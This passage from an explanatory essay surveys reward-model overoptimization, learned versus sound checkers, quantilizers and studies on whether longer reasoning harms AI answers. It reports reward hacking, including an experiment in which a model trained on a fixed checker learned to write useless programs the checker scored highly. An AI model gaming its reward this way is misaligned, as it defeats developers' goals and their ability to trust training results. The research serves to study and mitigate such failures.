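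More data therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the data part of the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises this part by less than 40%.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

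For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all proxy sizes, √log M explained 97–99% when the labels always followed the gold model, and about 95–96% when random noise reversed a third of them. But plain log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

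Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the budget K in line with log(pM). With a smaller budget, developers miss improvements the data could support, and with a larger one they risk overoptimizing. Doubling the data would add only about 0.7 to the budget. The experiments support this advice indirectly, since the fits concern the peak's height rather than the budget at which it occurs.

The theorem also does not explain the fall in true reward. Once K exceeds the data part of the limit, the limit becomes flat. The proof that an optimizer can come close to this limit uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. By the same Bayesian guarantee as before, optimizing this proxy harder cannot reduce the expected true reward if the prior is right. The expected true reward can fall only when the proxy departs from this ideal.

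The theorem also does not fully explain the close fit in the experiments. In the theorem, a comparison provides no information about any answer outside it, but every test answer in the experiments was new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing. The fit is still useful evidence about how reward models behave. However, because a model again stood in for people, the experiments do not show how well the law would hold for human preferences.

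### Learned checkers and sound ones

Optimization behaves differently when developers can check the goal directly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among short computer programs. A sound checker ran each program and counted how many of eight required outputs it got right. A learned checker used ridge regression to predict that score from the program's length and operations.

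A single random program scored 0.079 on average. With the sound checker, the score rose steadily to 0.831 at best-of-2,048. With the learned checker, it peaked near best-of-512, then fell to 0.104 while the checker's predictions kept rising.

The score did not fall in a larger replication with about 10 billion possible programs. With a weak learned checker, it levelled off at about 0.19, and with a stronger one, it was still rising at best-of-4,096. Learned checkers therefore do not always make the score fall, at least under this much selection, although both were increasingly inefficient compared with the sound checker.

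Reinforcement learning produced a much sharper decline. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using four sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Final reward | Final score on real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned checker, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned checker, updated with another AI model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned checker, updated with real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
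| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the checker that never changed, the score on real tests reached 0.617 during training and then collapsed. By the end, the language model was writing very short, useless programs that the checker rated highly. The updated checkers received new labels for a tenth of the recent programs every 25 steps. Each method had only one training run, but the differences are large.

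### What more data would fix

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish estimation error, which comes from limited data, from misspecification, where the target itself is wrong. The bias-variance tradeoff applies most directly to estimation error. Reward models trained on different samples of comparisons would overrate different answers, and best-of-N selects the answers that the reward model in use overrates. More comparisons reduce this variance, and a prior or a penalty on extreme solutions can also reduce it.

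None of that helps in the x + y example, which involves no sampling. It also doesn't help if people consistently prefer answers that only look right, because more comparisons from the same people would make the reward model match that preference more precisely.

Optimization can produce answers unlike the training data, which is a different problem because more comparisons of ordinary answers may reveal little about them. Labelling the unusual answers can help, as it did in the Python experiment. In Reddy M and Karmakar's small test, 150 labels for programs that the checker had selected improved the checker more than 1,500 labels for random programs did. That advantage disappeared in their tests on real code, so even targeted labelling is not a dependable remedy.

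### Limiting optimization

If developers can't fix the proxy, they can optimize it less. They can limit how far the model diverges from its initial version, penalize KL divergence during training, or stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. The model stopped diverging sooner, but it did not get a better gold reward for the same KL divergence.

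All of these methods require knowing roughly where to stop. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Developers can sometimes find the breaking point by checking a sample of results, but this is hardest for goals that people cannot judge reliably.

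A divergence budget also limits only the average change. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by making a few extreme outputs slightly more common. For example, raising the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which limit each action separately, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, presents this as a formal version of satisficing.

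Choosing at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can rise at most 1/q times. If one trusted action in 1,000 is disastrous, choosing from the top 10% leads to disaster at most 1 time in 100, and choosing from the top 1% at most 1 time in 10. Best-of-N has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely. In the bell-curve example, choosing from the top 10% gives an average true value of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for best-of-10, and both methods can increase expected harm at most tenfold.

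The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. Even a small risk per action can add up over many actions, and Taylor showed that quantilizers can do badly in repeated games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. They beat full optimization in all three tasks, but in two they did somewhat worse than imitating the human demonstrations. In the third, only the most selective quantilizer clearly did better than imitation.

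*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that optimizing less strongly in general would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. Training then ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, which gives the system less incentive to learn elaborate multi-step ways of exploiting its reward and does not necessarily make it worse at short tasks.

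## Does more reasoning make AI answers worse?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Users can often limit the length of this text with a reasoning budget, or choose an effort setting that makes a model reason more or less.

More reasoning usually improves answers, but a less-is-more effect would mean that it makes them worse past some point.

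### Questions without a settled answer

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) applies Gigerenzer's ideas directly to language models. It treats each reasoning step as a cue and predicts that extra steps make answers worse when a model can't estimate how reliable its own evidence is.

The prediction comes from a mathematical model in which each new cue gives an agent information about the world but also commits it more firmly to a view of how reliable its assumptions are. The model penalizes that commitment, so the best policy stops once the penalty for another cue exceeds the information gained. If each cue also outweighs all the later ones combined, this policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. But the agent stops early only because of the penalty. Another cue never reduces its expected information about the world, so the theorem does not show that more cues would make answers less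 accurate.

Bogdan then tested the prediction on seven models, having registered the analysis before collecting the data. Each model answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions about reasoning length, for a total of 7,875 responses. Thirty-one of the questions had no settled answer, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030. The other 14 were controls with definite answers, such as simple multiplications and probabilities.

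| Instruction | Scored as correct on the uncertain questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in at most 3 steps | 66.5% |
| Reason in about 7 steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no set length | 62.1% |

On average, scores were 12.7 points lower with reasoning than without it. After adjusting for differences between models and between questions, Bogdan estimated the drop at 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Accuracy on the controls fell by only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

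However, each of the 31 uncertain questions came with a list of possible answers, and a model's answer counted as correct only if it chose "cannot be determined". Bogdan left out the full collection's open-ended dilemmas, such as how to decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator, because scoring them would have required a panel of experts.

The experiment therefore measured how often models declined to answer. A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would have scored 100% on these questions, while one that correctly predicted the trade figure would have scored zero. Reasoning did make models more likely to pick a definite answer, which is a problem if their confidence is unfounded, but these scores can't show whether their predictions got worse. They are also an odd test of a theory about take-the-best, because that heuristic always makes a choice when a cue separates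 the options.

The length of the reasoning mattered much less than whether there was any. Scores fell by 10.6 points from direct answers to reasoning of up to three steps, but by only another 2.1 points from three steps to fifteen.

The effect also varied between models. It was clear in the three Qwen2.5 models, while results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed the same way but were inconclusive. Mistral 7B showed no clear effect, and reasoning helped Phi-3.5, the smallest model. In one planned check, Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question. The probability that reasoning was harmful overall then fell from almost 100% to 93.5%, just under the 95% threshold Bogdan had set. None of the seven models was a specialized reasoning model, so the study provides little evidence about the systems that reason the most.

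### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Longer reasoning could also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models tend to repeat the same mistake or to do something different each time. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into bias and variance. They then calculated its error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from inconsistency:

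error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. The measure does not show how large the errors are. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02 has an error-incoherence of 20%. Another with a squared bias of 0.002 and a variance of 0.008 has an error-incoherence of 80%, although its total error is a tenth as large.

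The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate an optimization procedure step by step. In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. But larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA, and they slightly reduced that share in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

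This variance differs from the variance in Gigerenzer and Brighton's 2009 explanation of heuristics. There, it came from training a method on different samples. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly, so a high variance does not mean that the model has overfitted or that a simpler one would do better. It does mean that combining several answers should help. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias alone:

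error = bias² + variance/E

If the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.08, a single answer has an error of 0.10, while the average of eight answers has an error of 0.03. The researchers found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, and it is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

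Longer reasoning is linked to more inconsistent errors even when the question stays the same. The researchers divided attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half, and the longer half had higher error-incoherence. Models do reason for longer about harder questions, but differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result.

Critics have suggested another explanation that this comparison would not rule out. Short arguments might make only one answer to a question plausible, while long arguments could make several plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The budget results somewhat support this caution, because letting models reason for longer mostly made their errors slightly more consistent. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, so the finding is not itself a less-is-more effect.

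Hägele and colleagues concluded more broadly that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Critics replied that the word "incoherence" suggests a muddled reasoner, although the measure is only a ratio. A very capable model that rarely errs could have an error-incoherence near 1 and still carry out a harmful plan. They also doubted that the mistakes small models make because they lack ability show what a far more capable system would try to do.

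These objections are strong, especially because the results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so. The researchers also caution that their tasks had clear targets. They worry that if developers specify a goal badly, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. A more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably, as in overoptimization, and averaging its answers would not help.

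### When accuracy falls

On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed several tasks to provoke this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, a model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant mathematical statements, and is then asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90%.

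When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. But this happened only when the model chose its own reasoning length, not when the researchers requested a particular one. R1's long reasoning may therefore have been a result of confusion rather than the cause.

In another task, closer to the research on heuristics, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best cue, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on weaker cues, and they became less accurate. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the model could use this extra information to correct its reasoning, and the problem largely disappeared.

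Some graphs show accuracy falling as a model reasons longer, even though no answer gets worse, because they count only the attempts still running. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and three currently have the right answer. If two of the correct attempts finish, one right and one wrong attempt remain, so the measured accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that this explained the falling curves they saw in small reasoning models.

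For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, accuracy on mathematics problems among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The attempts that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but excluding those that had finished lowered the average by 24.4 points.

To measure the harm directly, the researchers found 379 places where a smaller DeepSeek model already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. It ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Even stopping each attempt at the best moment, which would require knowing all the answers, would have raised the smaller model's score by only 1.8 points and the larger model's by 2.5.

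*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses. In six models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy measured at any point in it. But the researchers estimated accuracy at each point from only 16 test answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the real losses may be smaller.

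In tests from autumn 2026, more reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, higher reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *SciΠvot* (2026), which tests a lead researcher's judgments at turning points in a project, Sol's score fell from 36.1% at low effort to 29.2% at maximum effort, while the other four models improved.

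The gains can also be very large. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at its highest reasoning effort, but three other models each became less accurate at one of the increases in effort.

Average scores hide some losses too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents often solve more tasks at higher effort but fail some they solved at lower effort. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next at the same effort level.

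### Where extra computation pays off

Bogdan cites Sprague and colleagues, who found that chain-of-thought reasoning helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and brought little or no gain on most other tests. He also cites Stechly and colleagues, who found that extra steps made models worse at planning tasks where the models had no reliable way to check their plans.

A model can also use extra computation to make more attempts instead of longer ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes extending a single line of reasoning from making many complete attempts and choosing among them by voting or verification, and from searching through partial solutions.

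Verification matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid. On average ten will be valid, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 22,000. A sound checker can pick out the valid proofs however many attempts fail, whereas a vote could easily select a common mistake. Real attempts by one model are not fully independent, so this example only roughly shows why more attempts help.

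Gigerenzer has proposed a broader distinction, the stable-world principle, which holds that complex methods do best in stable, well-defined settings, while simple heuristics can do better under uncertainty. Mathematical proof fits the principle well, because the rules of mathematics don't change and a proof is either valid or not. Bogdan's results show only that reasoning made models less likely to decline to answer, so they support the principle less than they appear to.

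Other cases fit the principle badly. Counting an apple and an orange is a stable, well-defined task. Gema and colleagues also used logic puzzles whose clues determine a single solution, and when models chose their own reasoning length, their longer attempts were less accurate. The answers to factual questions may be stable too, yet *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with such questions. A likely reason is that a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

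The stable-world principle suits prediction better than reasoning, because a complex prediction method can learn patterns that later disappear. For reasoning, it is more useful to ask whether there is a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and a reliable mechanism can evaluate or combine them.

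This would explain why repeated review had mixed results in *SciΠvot*, where models reconsidered their answers without being told whether they were right. Across five models, the first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, but the second corrected 264 and introduced 305. It would also explain why models went wrong on the logic puzzles even though the solutions are easy to check, since a check helps only if the model carries it out properly.

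Models can sometimes do this checking themselves. Zhou and colleagues interrupted the smaller DeepSeek model at 90 points where it had the right answer and inserted a false hint into its reasoning that a different answer was correct. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost as often as without the hint.
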